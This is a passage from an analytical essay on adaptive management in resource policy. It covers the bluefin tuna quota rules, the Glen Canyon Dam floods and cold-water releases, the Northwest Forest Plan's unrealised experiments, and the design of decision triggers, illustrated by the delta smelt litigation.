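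Quotas last three years, and any change must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes. The upper limit protects fleets from sudden large cuts, but it slows the response to evidence that the stock is declining. If a quota of 20,647 tonnes needed a 28 per cent cut, the limit would allow only about half of it. The data are also old by the time they affect quotas. When the Commission set quotas in 2020, its newest gene-tagging estimate was for fish that were two years old in 2018, and those quotas ran until the end of 2023. The scientists include these limits and delays when they test the formula in simulation, so they can see whether the delays are tolerable.

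### Leaving the rule

The simulations could not cover every situation, so the procedure has a clause for exceptional circumstances. Each year the scientific committee checks whether the data, the stock or the fishery have moved outside the conditions simulated. Grounds for invoking the clause include missing data, important new knowledge about the fish, and a catch rate or gene-tagging estimate outside the range that contained 95 per cent of the simulated values.

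If the committee finds exceptional circumstances, it must judge their severity and advise on a response in the same year. If the formula's quota might be dangerously high, the guidelines make it a maximum, and an urgent stock assessment determines how much lower the quota should be. If the formula's quota might be too low, it becomes a minimum. The committee can also leave the quota unchanged and recommend more research or a new formula. It reviews the whole procedure every six years.

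The text forbids using this clause for "tinkering" with the quota, and only evidence presented to the scientific committee counts. A member that merely dislikes its quota would find the clause hard to use, although the members still make the final decision.

The committee has used the clause with restraint. In 2012 the aerial survey gave a very low count, on the edge of the tested range. The committee kept the quota because the Bali Procedure had performed well in simulations with few young fish, and asked for further analysis. In several later years it found exceptional circumstances, some favourable and some unfavourable, but did not recommend changing the quota.

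It did so again in 2026, when the catch rate for 2025 was unusually high. CCSBT reports that the committee judged the risk to the stock low because the trend was upward. The scientists had calculated the new quota a year earlier, so the unusual figure had not inflated it. A high catch rate is good news if accurate, but the catch rate is the one input that still comes from the fishing fleet's own records.

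### The recovery and its causes

The 2026 assessment put the stock at 28 per cent of its original reproductive capacity, with a range of 21 to 37 per cent, up from 23 per cent in 2023. According to CCSBT, projections suggest the stock will reach the 2035 target by 2028. In October 2026 the members agreed on a quota of 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, the largest increase the formula allows. Japan's share had already risen to 7,247 tonnes for 2024 to 2026, more than it had before the 2006 cut.

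The formula doesn't account for all of the stock's apparent rise. Japan's quota was halved four years before the Bali Procedure began, and stricter checks probably reduced unreported fishing. A few good years for young fish could also have helped. Part of the rise may come from changes in measurement, because the Commission switched from spawning biomass to reproductive capacity in 2017 and revised its models as genetic data arrived.

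The clearer achievement is that members, who once went six years without agreeing on a quota, now adopt the one the formula produces. Adopting it has been easy since 2018 because quotas have stayed level or risen. The formula's asymmetric response to a shortage of young fish has not yet required a large cut.

Parties that disagree about the facts can still agree on a rule if they first test it against the ways they might be wrong. The rule also needs data that the regulated parties cannot falsify, and a clause for exceptional circumstances that states who may invoke it, on what evidence, and what happens next.

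## Glen Canyon Dam: river experiments run by a committee of interested parties

At Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River in northern Arizona, the interested parties have argued over each experiment since the 1990s, whereas the tuna commission's members now mostly accept the quota their formula produces. The dam's programme has its own science centre, triggers based on measurements and a long series of experiments, but no rule obliges the government to act when conditions reach a trigger.

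### What the dam did to the canyon

The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many dams in the western states, completed Glen Canyon Dam in 1963. The reservoir behind it, Lake Powell, can hold more than 26 million acre-feet of water (an acre-foot would cover an acre one foot deep). The Colorado River runs from the dam through Marble Canyon and then the Grand Canyon.

Before the dam began holding back water in 1963, the river rose each spring with muddy snowmelt and fell in summer, leaving fresh sand along its banks. That sand now settles in Lake Powell, the reservoir behind the dam. The U.S. Geological Survey (2026) puts the sand supply below the dam at less than 5 per cent of what it was. The sandbars have shrunk as a result. Rafters camp on them, young fish shelter beside them, and sand blown from them covers archaeological sites and protects the sites from erosion.

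The dam also affected the river's fish. For decades it released cold, clear water in volumes that rose and fell each day with the demand for electricity. This suited the rainbow trout that people had stocked for anglers but was bad for the humpback chub, a now-threatened native fish that lives only in the Colorado basin.

### Who advises, who measures and who decides

The Grand Canyon Protection Act of 1992 required the Secretary of the Interior to run the dam in a way that protects and improves the canyon's natural, cultural and recreational value. An environmental review finished in 1995 found that much about the effects of different water releases was still uncertain and recommended adaptive management. Secretary Bruce Babbitt set up a programme for it in January 1997.

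The Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program centres on the Adaptive Management Work Group, which brings together federal agencies, the seven states that share the river, Native American tribes, buyers of the dam's electricity, environmental groups, anglers and rafters. The group meets two or three times a year and makes recommendations, but the Secretary of the Interior decides. The Grand Canyon Monitoring and Research Center, part of the Geological Survey, does most of the science. Outside panels whose members take no part in the monitoring review that science, according to the program's *GCDAMP Administration*.

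Individual experiments follow another route. A technical team makes a recommendation to a leadership team, which advises the Interior Department. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Adaptive Management Program* lists the bodies that advised on a flood proposed for autumn 2025: five Interior agencies, the seven states and the Western Area Power Administration, which sells the dam's electricity. The list includes no environmental or recreation group. Tribes receive separate notice and an invitation to consult.

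The law also prevents the programme from deciding the largest question, which is how much water the states receive. A 1922 compact entitles the group of states upstream of the dam and the group downstream to 7.5 million acre-feet a year each, and a 1944 treaty promises Mexico another 1.5 million. The 1992 Act leaves these entitlements alone, so the programme can change only the timing of releases and the pipes they go through. Electricity was always a secondary purpose of the dam, and in law it ranks below both water deliveries and the conservation of endangered species.

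### Artificial floods

The programme's best-known experiments are artificial floods, officially called "high-flow experiments". For a few days, operators release water through bypass tubes as well as the turbines, and the fast water picks up sand from the riverbed and drops it along the banks. Water that goes through the bypass tubes generates no electricity.

The first flood, in spring 1996, ran for a week at 45,000 cubic feet per second, nearly twice the usual maximum. Scientists expected it to build sandbars from sand that had built up on the riverbed over several years. New sandbars did appear, but much of their sand came from the lower parts of older ones. The river turned out to carry most new sand away within months.

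For the second flood, in November 2004, managers waited until storms had washed fresh sand into the river. Sandbars grew in the upstream half of Marble Canyon, close to where that sand enters. In a 2006 report quoted in slides from the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), David Topping and colleagues concluded that frequent short floods, each following a new supply of sand, might extend the gains downstream. A third flood followed in March 2008.

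In 2012 the Interior Department turned this finding into a standing protocol. Scientists measure the sand that the Paria River, a tributary just below the dam, brings in during the storm season, and use a model to estimate how much remains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Paria has delivered 800,000 tonnes since July and 200,000 have washed downstream. Planners could run a flood that would remove 500,000 tonnes, but they would shorten or shrink one that would remove 700,000, because a flood should not remove more than the 600,000 tonnes of new sand that remain.

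Under the protocol the Department ran floods in November 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. In 2016 it made the protocol part of a 20-year plan for the dam. A flood in April 2023 tested a different schedule, after unusually low releases over the winter had let sand build up. Grams, Topping and Salter (2025), in *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River*, found that this flood built sandbars at least as well as the earlier ones. They think the goal for sand may be achievable even in a long drought, though probably only with substantial changes to how the dam operates.

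### Enough sand and no flood

The 2023 flood was the only one between the end of 2018 and the end of 2025. On four other occasions from 2021 on, planners had enough sand to propose one and managers postponed or refused it:

| Proposed flood | Size | Outcome | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2021 | 60 hours | Refused | Drought and a low Lake Powell |
| Autumn 2024 | 40,400 cubic feet per second for 72 hours | Postponed to spring | |
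| Spring 2025 | 41,900 for 60 hours | Refused | Work on the dam and in the river |
| Autumn 2025 | 33,000 for 27 hours | Refused | Government shutdown |

These reasons had merit. The 2021 flood would have lowered Lake Powell by about two feet, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, when officials had just released water from reservoirs upstream to raise it by three. In 2025 scientists could not have monitored the flood during the shutdown, which left little reason to run the experiment. Planners had also had to reduce the peak flow because two of the dam's generating units were out of service.

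By February 2026 there was again enough sand, this time for a flood in May or June. In September, Walton (2026) reported in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems* that the administration had decided against releases even though conditions had met the scientific thresholds for them.

Too little sand rules out a flood, but enough sand only starts a discussion about whether to hold one. In spring 2024 there was too little, and the Bureau of Reclamation (2024) explained that it had therefore not begun a decision. The Department revised the protocol in July 2024 so that planners count sand over a full year and can postpone an autumn flood until spring. If they then recommend against the flood "despite sufficient sediment", whatever sand remains counts towards the next year. The revision makes it easier both to use sand that arrives at an awkward time and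 to put off using it.

In April 2025 the monitoring centre told the programme's technical group that managers should make every attempt to run a flood when conditions trigger one, if they want to reach their own goal for sand. In February 2026 it told the work group that floods generally build sandbars, but that the amount of sand high on the banks is falling because floods are rare and erosion continues.

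### Cold water against smallmouth bass

The newest experiment responds to a danger that hardly existed when the programme began. Smallmouth bass, which eat young chub, have lived near the warm surface of Lake Powell since the 1980s. As drought lowered the lake, that warm layer sank towards the turbine intakes, and bass began to pass through the dam. About half survive, and the water below is now warm enough for them to breed. Biologists first found bass just below the dam in 2022. The Bureau of Reclamation warns that if the fish become established there, control would be "difficult, expensive, and likely unsuccessful". It is therefore critical that managers have enough warning to act before that happens.

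In July 2024 the Department approved a response called "cool mix". Operators release colder water through bypass tubes about 100 feet below the turbine intakes and mix it with the warm water from the turbines. They aim to keep the river below about 60°F (15.5°C), because bass may spawn in warmer water. The release would begin once the average temperature at a chosen point on the river had exceeded that level for three consecutive days.

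| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 9 July to 18 November | 3 August to 20 October, with a pause |
| Stretch of river to be cooled | 61 miles | 30 miles |
| Cost of replacement electricity | $19 million | $6.5 million |

The Bureau of Reclamation's *‘Cool Mix’ flows resume at Glen Canyon Dam* (2025) attributes the smaller release in the second year to a lesson from the first. Managers expected to stop the bass from breeding with less than a quarter as much water bypassing the turbines as in the first year.

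Officials say the releases prevented spawning in both years. The evidence is encouraging but inconclusive, because there was no comparable stretch of river without the treatment, and by the second season managers had also altered the 12-mile slough, a warm backwater below the dam. If bass failed to breed in 2025, the cold water, the work on the slough or both could be responsible. At the work group's February 2026 meeting, members were still debating whether the releases were effective and necessary.

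The following summer was a much harder test because the basin had its worst snowpack on record, Lake Powell was only 23 per cent full, and officials expected replacement electricity to cost about $25 million. *The river that supplies 40 million Americans is down to 23%* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports that the Colorado River Energy Distributors Association, which represents about 155 buyers of federal hydropower, wrote to Interior Secretary Doug Burgum in May to oppose the releases. The association asked what remedy for the bass could consistently cost more than $20 million to $30 million a year. Heather Whitlaw of the US Fish and Wildlife Service replied, in effect, that there might be no remedy, telling a meeting that without cold water "we are certainly just giving up on the future" for any recovery of the chub.

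The Bureau of Reclamation refused the release, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns". By then the river was at about 69°F and had regularly exceeded the trigger for more than a month, according to Newsday (2026). The Bureau said it would instead catch bass, alter backwaters and work towards permanent structures. The energy association was pleased with the decision, but American Rivers, a conservation group, said it hoped it was not "a death sentence to humpback chub".

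The chub were not yet in trouble. The February monitoring report found strong populations, and the warmer water had helped them grow and reproduce. Cold water takes away some of that benefit, but it protects chub from predators, and the trout need it to survive. Managers therefore have to decide how much electricity and chub growth they are willing to give up to reduce the risk of an invasion.

### Much science and little change

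Susskind, Camacho and Schenk's *Collaborative Planning and Adaptive Management in Glen Canyon* (2010) is the best-known critique of the programme. After thirteen years, with a budget that had reached about $11 million a year, the programme had neither stabilized the ecosystem below the dam nor made much progress on the conflicts over it. Susskind and his colleagues complained that three floods had produced knowledge without changing the long-term operating rules. They did not blame the scientists, whose experiments they thought valuable, and they thought adaptive management was well suited to the dam.

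They blamed the programme's design. Congress told the Secretary to protect the canyon, but never said how much water storage or electricity to give up to do it. The Interior Department then set up a committee without following well-known practices for resolving disputes, such as using neutral mediators, establishing facts jointly and putting agreements in writing. Under these conditions, the water and power interests had little reason to compromise, because existing operations suited them and continued for as long as the argument lasted. In a later article, *A critical assessment of collaborative adaptive management in practice*, Susskind, Camacho and Schenk (2012) concluded that such programmes generally should start with clear overarching goals.

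Another complaint is that the law ranks endangered fish above electricity, so a committee that treats both as interests to balance may give away protection that the fish already had.

Some of the critique is out of date. The 2012 protocol, the 2016 plan and the 2024 revision all changed the operating rules in response to research. Susskind and colleagues also thought the floods had greatly benefited the chub, whereas the 2026 monitoring report credits warm water. But the critique's main point has held up better than the programme's defenders might have hoped in 2018, when there had been five floods in seven years.

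The defenders still have a good case, because the programme has tested predictions and found some of them wrong, which many programmes called adaptive have not done. One example is the sand that was missing in 1996. Another is the "bug flows" of 2018 to 2020 and 2022, when operators held the river steady at weekends from May to August so that insect eggs laid at the waterline would not dry out. Scientists expected more midges, an important food for fish. After three summers they had found more caddisflies but no increase in midges, and anglers were catching more trout. The Geological Survey had designed the experiment with the power administration to limit the loss of electricity, which probably explains why it was easier to repeat than a flood.

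Parties with a long history of hostility have also met in the forum for almost thirty years and worked from shared data. Carl Walters called the programme one of the few successful applications of adaptive management, though not a perfect one. In 2025 the seven states supported the cold-water releases, even though these reduced the dam's power output.

### A science centre that depends on others for money

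The monitoring centre does not run the dam or sell electricity, which gives it the kind of independence that matters most for its findings. It has repeatedly reported that the Department's refusals are causing the canyon to lose sand. The tuna commission had no comparable body when it most needed one.

The centre's funding is less secure. The centre and the Bureau of Reclamation both belong to the Interior Department, and the work group, which includes electricity buyers, makes recommendations on the centre's work plan. In 2000 Congress capped the programme's spending. According to Susskind and colleagues, members of the work group complained that one party had gone outside the process and that nobody had called a meeting to discuss it. The cap, adjusted for inflation, is now about $14.5 million. The 2025–27 work plan did not fund modelling of how sandbars respond to floods, and in August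 2026 the work group was considering a draft motion on 2027 budgets, published by the Bureau of Reclamation (2026), that allowed for further cuts.

When underfunding leaves data missing in these programmes, decisions predictably favour what people are already doing. Hunters kept their season when the duck survey failed. At Glen Canyon, the Department cancelled the flood because the shutdown threatened monitoring, and the dam kept running as usual.

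### Capture or deadlock

Water and power interests have not necessarily captured the programme. The Bureau of Reclamation both regulates and operates the dam, and electricity sales pay into a fund that maintains it, so the Bureau has its own reasons to want the turbines running, whether or not anyone lobbies it. A thoroughly captured programme would also have been unlikely to give up $19 million worth of other people's electricity to protect a fish, or to publish evidence against its own decisions.

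Most of the record looks more like deadlock, in which several parties can stop a change and none can compel one, so existing practice continues even if nobody has corrupted the process. A flood needs enough sand, a high enough lake, working equipment, available staff and an acceptable cost, all in the same few weeks. If each of the last four conditions held 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then even with enough sand a flood could go ahead only about 41 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A series of reasonable refusals can therefore still defeat the programme's purpose. Ordinary dam operation doesn't have to meet these conditions, although the sandbars keep eroding while it continues.

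The refusal of 2026 is closer to capture. Conditions had far exceeded the trigger, the stated reason was the interest of one group, and that group had appealed directly to the Secretary. But the timing doesn't prove that the appeal changed the decision, and keeping electricity affordable during a record drought is a legitimate public aim. The problem is that nobody had agreed beforehand how high the cost would have to be to justify a refusal, so the Secretary was free to decide that after the cost was known.

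Capture and deadlock need different remedies. Independent data and limits on lobbying can reduce capture, but they won't end a deadlock between parties who accept the same data and want different things. To end a deadlock, someone with authority has to rank the goals. The programme cannot do this alone, because the level of Lake Powell, which largely determines how warm the river gets, depends on water-sharing rules made elsewhere. In August 2026, the Interior Department issued new water-sharing rules for 2027 and 2028.

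Independent monitoring can show that a trigger has been reached, but it does not force anyone to act. If interested parties help run a programme, its founders need to rank the competing goals at the start. The triggered action should then go ahead unless a named official refuses it in writing on grounds the parties agreed in advance.

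## The Northwest Forest Plan: a promise to adapt that was mostly not kept

Managers at Glen Canyon Dam have at least run experiments. The Northwest Forest Plan of 1994 set aside an area of federal forest about the size of Delaware for experiments in the Pacific Northwest, but the US government carried out very few. *The evolution of adaptive management on Forest Service lands* (Bormann, 2014) describes the plan as the first large-scale application of adaptive management in forestry.

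### The plan and its test areas

By the early 1990s, lawsuits to protect threatened species had led courts to halt logging on federal land in western Washington, western Oregon and north-western California. The best known was the northern spotted owl, which nests in old forest. President Bill Clinton held a conference in Portland in 1993 and asked a team of experts for ways to protect the species while keeping as much of the forests' economic value as possible. The government chose one of their options. The U.S. Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management carry out the resulting plan, which covers 24.5 million acres, according to the Forest Service's *Northwest Forest Plan & Amendment*.

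The plan put caution first. Reserves and other protected land made up nearly 80 per cent of the area, and detailed rules, called standards and guidelines, restricted logging on much of the rest. The experts were uncertain how the forests would respond. *Adaptive Management and the Northwest Forest Plan* (Stankey, Bormann and colleagues, 2003) describes adaptive management as the long-term half of the strategy. The reserves would protect the owls for the time being, while experiments showed which rules the agencies could safely change.

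For this purpose the plan created ten adaptive management areas, covering about 1.5 million acres, or 6 per cent of the land. Each had its own emphasis. One question was how best to restore old-growth habitat in plantations, the even-aged stands that foresters had planted after clearcutting. Foresters could thin some stands heavily and others lightly, leave a third group alone, and compare them over the following decades. If a standard proved useless or harmful, the agencies could revise it for the whole region.

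### Two large experiments

Stankey and his colleagues interviewed 50 people, including 19 coordinators of the areas and eight of the scientists assigned to them. *Learning to Manage a Complex Ecosystem* (Stankey, Bormann and Clark, 2006), a fuller evaluation for the Forest Service, added surveys of more than 400 citizens and more than 100 managers. It concluded that "virtually no" testing of the standards and guidelines had taken place. Staff described almost any activity inside an area as adaptive management, whatever its purpose, and kept few records that others could learn from.

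The 2003 article does describe two large experiments. In one, managers of 57,000 acres at Blue River, Oregon, had begun to imitate the pattern of natural disturbances such as fire, as an alternative to the plan's fixed reserves. They had no untreated area for comparison and had not repeated the trial elsewhere, although modelling and similar work nearby supported their interpretation.

The other experiment, at Five Rivers on the Oregon coast, had a better design. Managers were to compare three ways of combining work on roads, plantations and streams, trying each on four randomly assigned areas of about 1,300 acres. If one strategy did better on all four of its areas, chance differences between the areas would be unlikely to explain it. Scientists at Glen Canyon can't run side-by-side trials like these because they have only one dam.

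The programme also brought managers and local people together on field trips and in small meetings, which improved their understanding of one another. About half of the managers thought the programme was building trust and cooperation, but slightly less than a third of the citizens agreed.

Most of the interviewees worked in the programme, and two of the researchers had helped set up its network of scientists, so both groups had reason to blame lack of support from above. But a later review of the scientific literature, *Twenty-five years of the Northwest Forest Plan* (Spies, Long and colleagues, 2019), gives much the same account. Managers dropped adaptive management after a few years as budgets shrank. They also stopped tracking whether staff had carried out the plan's measures, which made it hard to learn even from ordinary work.

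### Why so little happened

The agencies began funding the work in 1994, but much of the support disappeared in 1998 as budgets fell and regional priorities changed. The Forest Service's research station in the region then stopped paying for the scientists it had assigned to the areas. Coordinators had to rely largely on local budgets, where an experiment that might produce useful results in twenty years competed with the current year's work.

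Staff time also declined. Most coordinators started close to full time but were soon spending only 20 to 25 per cent of their hours on the role. Their enthusiasm impressed Stankey and colleagues, but they had no training for the role and no support staff. They described their ranks as "only one deep", so an area could lose its expertise when one person left. Some of the coordinators' coworkers resented the attention the areas received and were reluctant to help.

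Precautionary rules also blocked experiments meant to test them. In one area, a researcher proposed trying different ways of managing streamside forest to encourage old-growth conditions. Fishery biologists and regulators objected because the researcher could not guarantee that the experiment wouldn't harm salmon. They wanted sound scientific evidence of safety beforehand, even though experiments are done to get evidence that nobody yet has.

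The regulators had a serious argument that adaptive management is a poor fit where mistakes are permanent, as the extinction of a salmon run would be. But a trial on a few stretches of stream need not endanger a whole population, and the existing rules were risky too, since nobody had tested whether they worked. Stankey and colleagues point out that a cautious policy can also lead to a species' extinction if it fails.

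The law was only part of the explanation. In 2000 the office coordinating the plan between agencies confirmed that staff could depart from the standards inside the adaptive management areas under certain conditions. Staff rarely used this freedom, and the researchers found little sign that the agencies had tried to win the regulators' support.

It was also unclear who was in charge. The Forest Service's regional headquarters for Oregon and Washington deliberately gave no instructions on how to run the areas, because it wanted local staff to find their own solutions. It never told them why, and they took its silence for lack of interest. The agencies also had not settled what evidence would be enough to change a standard. Interviewees thought a change was unlikely, even with good results, unless regulators or environmental groups became more involved.

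Finally, officials had little to gain from admitting that they might be wrong. An official who approves a test of a rule concedes that the rule may be mistaken and may be blamed if the test does damage. Following a rule that doesn't work is much less risky. Coordinators and managers said that their agencies did not judge them on experimentation or risk-taking. Some staff avoided the issue by saying that the agencies had always been adaptive and didn't need to change.

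### The monitoring that lasted

Other parts of the plan did much better. Scientists have continuously monitored old forest, streams, spotted owls and marbled murrelets (seabirds that nest in old trees). Spies and colleagues call this 25-year record unparalleled. It shows that the plan protected the remaining old growth from clearcutting and that logging of old-growth trees on federal land has essentially stopped.

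Spotted owls have declined anyway. A major reason is competition from the barred owl, which has spread into the region and which the 1994 plan did not address. Severe fires have become the main cause of lost nesting habitat. Spies and colleagues think that the owls would have declined faster without the plan, but that its reserves alone will not be enough for them to recover.

Monitoring can reveal a decline without showing what would stop it. Removing barred owls might help, but it is costly and raises ethical objections. Protecting more of the dense forest might help in wet areas, but in dry ones it would make severe fires more likely. Dry forest that used to burn often makes up 43 per cent of the plan area, and Spies and colleagues conclude that the plan's approach to reserves does not suit it. If the agencies had begun trials of thinning and controlled burning there in 1994, they would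 have had 25 years of results by the time of that review.

Even monitoring had limits. The plan required managers to look for about 400 lesser-known species before logging or other work that might harm them. These surveys proved too expensive. Although the requirement remained in the plan, Spies and colleagues describe the programme as terminated, which left little information about rare species.

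Bormann, Haynes and Martin (2007), in *Adaptive management of forest ecosystems*, judge the plan's first ten years more favourably. They argue that formal steps for adapting, together with a commitment to monitoring, worked better than setting land aside. In the paper's view, managers completed one adaptive loop when they used the monitoring results to set new priorities. This counts in the plan's favour, although the loop took a decade and left the standards largely untested.

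The monitoring probably lasted because it was easier to agree to. It cost money, but nobody had to take a risk with a threatened species or admit that a rule might be wrong.

### Amending the plan

Governments have set out to revise the plan's rules without waiting for experiments. In 2002 the George W. Bush administration announced that it would revise the requirement to survey for rare species and the plan's strategy for streams and rivers, although the areas meant for testing such rules had produced almost no results.

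The current attempt to amend the plan formally began in December 2023. The Northwest Forest Plan Federal Advisory Committee, whose 21 members came from tribes, environmental groups, the timber industry, science and local government, advised on it. Its *Northwest Forest Plan Amendment Federal Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2024) include a section on removing barriers to adaptive management. The adaptive management areas were supposed to help find alternatives to the old-forest reserves, but the committee's glossary describes them as land managed in the same way as the reserves.

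The Forest Service published a draft in November 2024 and received more than 3,400 comments. It had expected to reach a decision in March 2026, according to its *Northwest Forest Plan Amendment* page. In October 2025, under the Trump administration, it said it would write a new draft instead, as Ehrlich (2025) reported in *Forest Service restarts effort to change decades-old Pacific Northwest forest policy*. The agency plans to take public comment in summer 2026 and make a final decision in early 2028, more than 33 years after the original plan, according to a Forest Service press release that Bagett (2026) reprinted in March.

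The Oregon Board of Forestry (2026) expected the new version to redefine the reserves around older trees and to reduce the survey requirement. Timber groups have largely welcomed the restart, while environmental groups fear more logging in mature and old forest. Both sides have a long record of what has happened to the owls and the old forest, but much less evidence about what would happen under different rules.

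### How typical the forest plan is

In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Carl Walters (1997) reviews 25 planning exercises from his own attempts over 20 years to put adaptive management into practice. Seven led to fairly large experiments, and only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other cases the planners couldn't find a practical experiment. The rest ended without a visible result or got stuck in "an apparently endless process of model development and refinement".

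That last outcome is a cause of failure that the forest plan does not illustrate. In seven of Walters's cases, agencies kept investing in background data and more complex computer models instead of running the experiment, apparently hoping that enough detail would reveal the right policy. Walters argues that it won't, because more detail requires more assumptions, many backed by little data, and one badly wrong survival rate can ruin a forecast.

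Agencies can also make an experiment too small to answer the question. When Walters and a colleague proposed reducing fishing for Fraser River sockeye across the whole fishery, government biologists suggested changing the number of spawning fish at only one or a few sites, which would have cost the fleet less. Walters objected that salmon might recolonize abandoned spawning grounds only when numbers rose throughout the river, which a small trial could not show.

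Walters also blames officials and researchers who saw experiments as a threat to their programmes, and conflicts between conservation goals. For instance, some endangered species had done well under the old management, and restoring the ecosystem would put them at risk.

Ten years later, *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters 2007) reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most had failed in that nobody ever ran an experimental programme, and the few that ran one had serious monitoring problems. Walters traces most of the failures to a lack of resources for monitoring, decision-makers' unwillingness to admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to lead the work. All three were present in the Northwest forests.

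Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the scientific literature more systematically. In October 2011 they looked for English-language articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation, then narrowed the results in stages:

| What remained | Number |
|---|---|
| Articles that mentioned adaptive management | 1,336 |
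| Articles that gave it a prominent place | 316 |
| Articles that claimed to carry it out | 61 |
| Separate projects in those 61 articles | 54 |
| Projects with quantitative results | 27 |
| Projects that compared results with an underlying model | 13 |

The paper's summary describes the final 13 differently, as the projects with published monitoring data. They include the Northwest Forest Plan, the duck programme and Glen Canyon Dam. Only five of the 13 both monitored at regular intervals and adjusted their practice in response, so inclusion does not guarantee success. The five include the duck programme but not the forest plan.

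### Plans that only promise to adjust

*Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies* (Fischman and Ruhl, 2016) analysed the federal court opinions published up to the start of 2015 on agencies' adaptive management plans. The main faults judges found were unclear objectives and procedures, no monitoring thresholds, and no stated action to follow when monitoring reached a threshold.

AM-lite plans have these gaps. An AM-lite plan for the invented perch lake might include the promise that "the authority will monitor the fish and adjust the catch limit as appropriate", without specifying how many fish the authority wants, what count would cause concern, or what would happen then. The authority could count the perch every spring, never change the limit, and still claim to have kept its promise.

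AM-lite appeals to agencies because it lets a project start now and postpones the hard decisions. It also gives critics few specific commitments to enforce, although courts have rejected some plans as too vague. The forest plan was more substantial, with land, staff and some money for experiments. But it shared AM-lite's most important gap, since nobody had settled what evidence would justify changing a rule.

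### What the surveys miss

None of these counts measures how often adaptive management fails. The 1,336 articles in the search by Westgate and colleagues include theory, reviews and general discussion, so the search does not show that 95 per cent of attempts failed. It would miss an agency that adapts its rules well but never publishes an article about it. It can also miss failures because, as Westgate and colleagues note, researchers rarely publish incomplete studies. The search found 58 articles about projects that were only starting and 61 about projects under way or finished. This could mean that the method was spreading or that many projects never got past planning.

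Westgate and colleagues searched for the term "adaptive management", so they could also miss projects that use another name. They found no fisheries project that claimed to practise it. The southern bluefin tuna commission adopted its quota formula in the year of their search, but calls it a "management procedure". The search may have missed other successes for the same reason.

Walters drew the 25 cases from personal experience and judged them by a strict standard, which requires a deliberate experiment. A passive programme that updates its rules every year, as the duck programme does, could fail to meet it. Fischman and Ruhl could study only plans challenged in court, and a well-designed plan may give opponents less reason to sue. The surveys do not compare adaptive programmes with similar conventional ones, so they cannot show which left the fish or forests better off. Their agreement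 still matters, because they used different kinds of evidence and all found that agencies promise adaptive management far more often than they carry it out.

If a plan relies on experiments to correct its rules, its founders need to authorize those experiments in advance, protect their funding, and name someone who must act on the results. Otherwise an agency can monitor a problem for decades and still not know which rule change would solve it.

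## Delta smelt and Nevada groundwater: trigger points tested in court

The agencies behind the Northwest Forest Plan never decided what evidence would justify changing a rule. A trigger specifies that evidence in advance. *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning* (Schultz and Nie, 2012) examines how American agencies use triggers to manage public land and wildlife. In one example, the timber company Plum Creek had to revise or strengthen its streamside protections if logging warmed a stream by 1°C.

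### The parts of a trigger

An earlier report, Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision Making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, recommends that triggered actions be enforceable and have timelines fixed beforehand. It also wants plans to state who will design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring. Together with the examples, these recommendations suggest that a complete trigger has six parts. The authority on the invented perch lake might write one like this:

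| Part | Perch lake |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Number of perch in the April survey |
| Baseline | 10,000, the average of the last ten surveys |
| Threshold | 20 per cent below the baseline |
| Required action | Cut the catch limit from 2,000 to 1,000 |
| Deadline | 1 June, when the season opens |
| Person who must act | The authority's chief fisheries officer |

The threshold, whether it is a number of fish or a capability level set by an AI company, is only one of the six. The baseline is easy to overlook. On the Pinedale Anticline, a gas field in Wyoming, a 15 per cent decline in mule deer requires the Bureau of Land Management to choose a remedy from a list. If a herd has already lost half its animals when officials write such a plan, a further 15 per cent decline is a much later warning than it sounds. Some of the groups in Schultz and Nie's cases wanted more cautious triggers for this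 reason.

Officials also need to say what crossing a threshold means. Schultz and Nie compare triggers to traffic lights. A red trigger marks a legal limit, a yellow one warns of harm while there is still time to change course, and a green one allows an activity. Montana's wolf plan uses a green trigger to permit hunting when the state has more than 20 breeding pairs. The National Park Service lost a 2008 case about snowmobiles in Yellowstone because it had not made such distinctions clear. Noise and air pollution had crossed its thresholds several times. The Service argued that the thresholds were only warnings, but it could not say what level would be unacceptable.

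### Delta smelt: thresholds that led to meetings

The delta smelt is a small fish that lives only in the delta of California's Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers. Two of the world's largest water projects, one federal and one state, pump water out of the delta, and the pumps kill smelt. The fish live only a year or two, so their numbers can change fast. An index based on an autumn survey fell from 863 in 1999 to 74 in 2004, the lowest on record.

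Under the Endangered Species Act, federal agencies must make sure their actions are not likely to jeopardize a protected species' survival. In 2005 the US Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the projects passed this test, although it expected them to harm smelt. It relied on several protective measures, chiefly a new set of triggers called the Delta Smelt Risk Assessment Matrix. The matrix had six criteria, including the previous autumn's index, the presence of spawning females, how close the fish were to the pumps, and how many the pumps were catching. Staff would update the data at least once a week.

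If the data met any of these criteria, the agencies running the pumps informed a working group drawn from state and federal bodies. The group decided whether it needed to meet and, if it met, whether to recommend one of four actions, such as pumping less water. A management team then decided whether to accept the recommendation.

Conservation and sport-fishing groups sued, and in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Kempthorne* (2007) the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled this arrangement unlawful. An agency that relies on protective measures to pass the Act's test must show that they are "reasonably specific, certain to occur, and capable of implementation". The judge described the matrix as "in substance an organizational flow chart" because it required only a process of meetings and recommendations. The groups had not criticized the monitoring. The matrix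 had detailed indicators and thresholds, but no required action or deadline.

California's Department of Water Resources argued that this flexibility was deliberate. It said nobody could estimate the total number of smelt or explain why it varied so much from year to year, so a fixed response might often be wrong. The department also offered evidence that the agencies had acted on triggers twice in 2005, but the judge excluded it because those events came after the Service's decision. The judge therefore ruled on what the agencies had committed to do, not on how well the matrix worked in its first two years.

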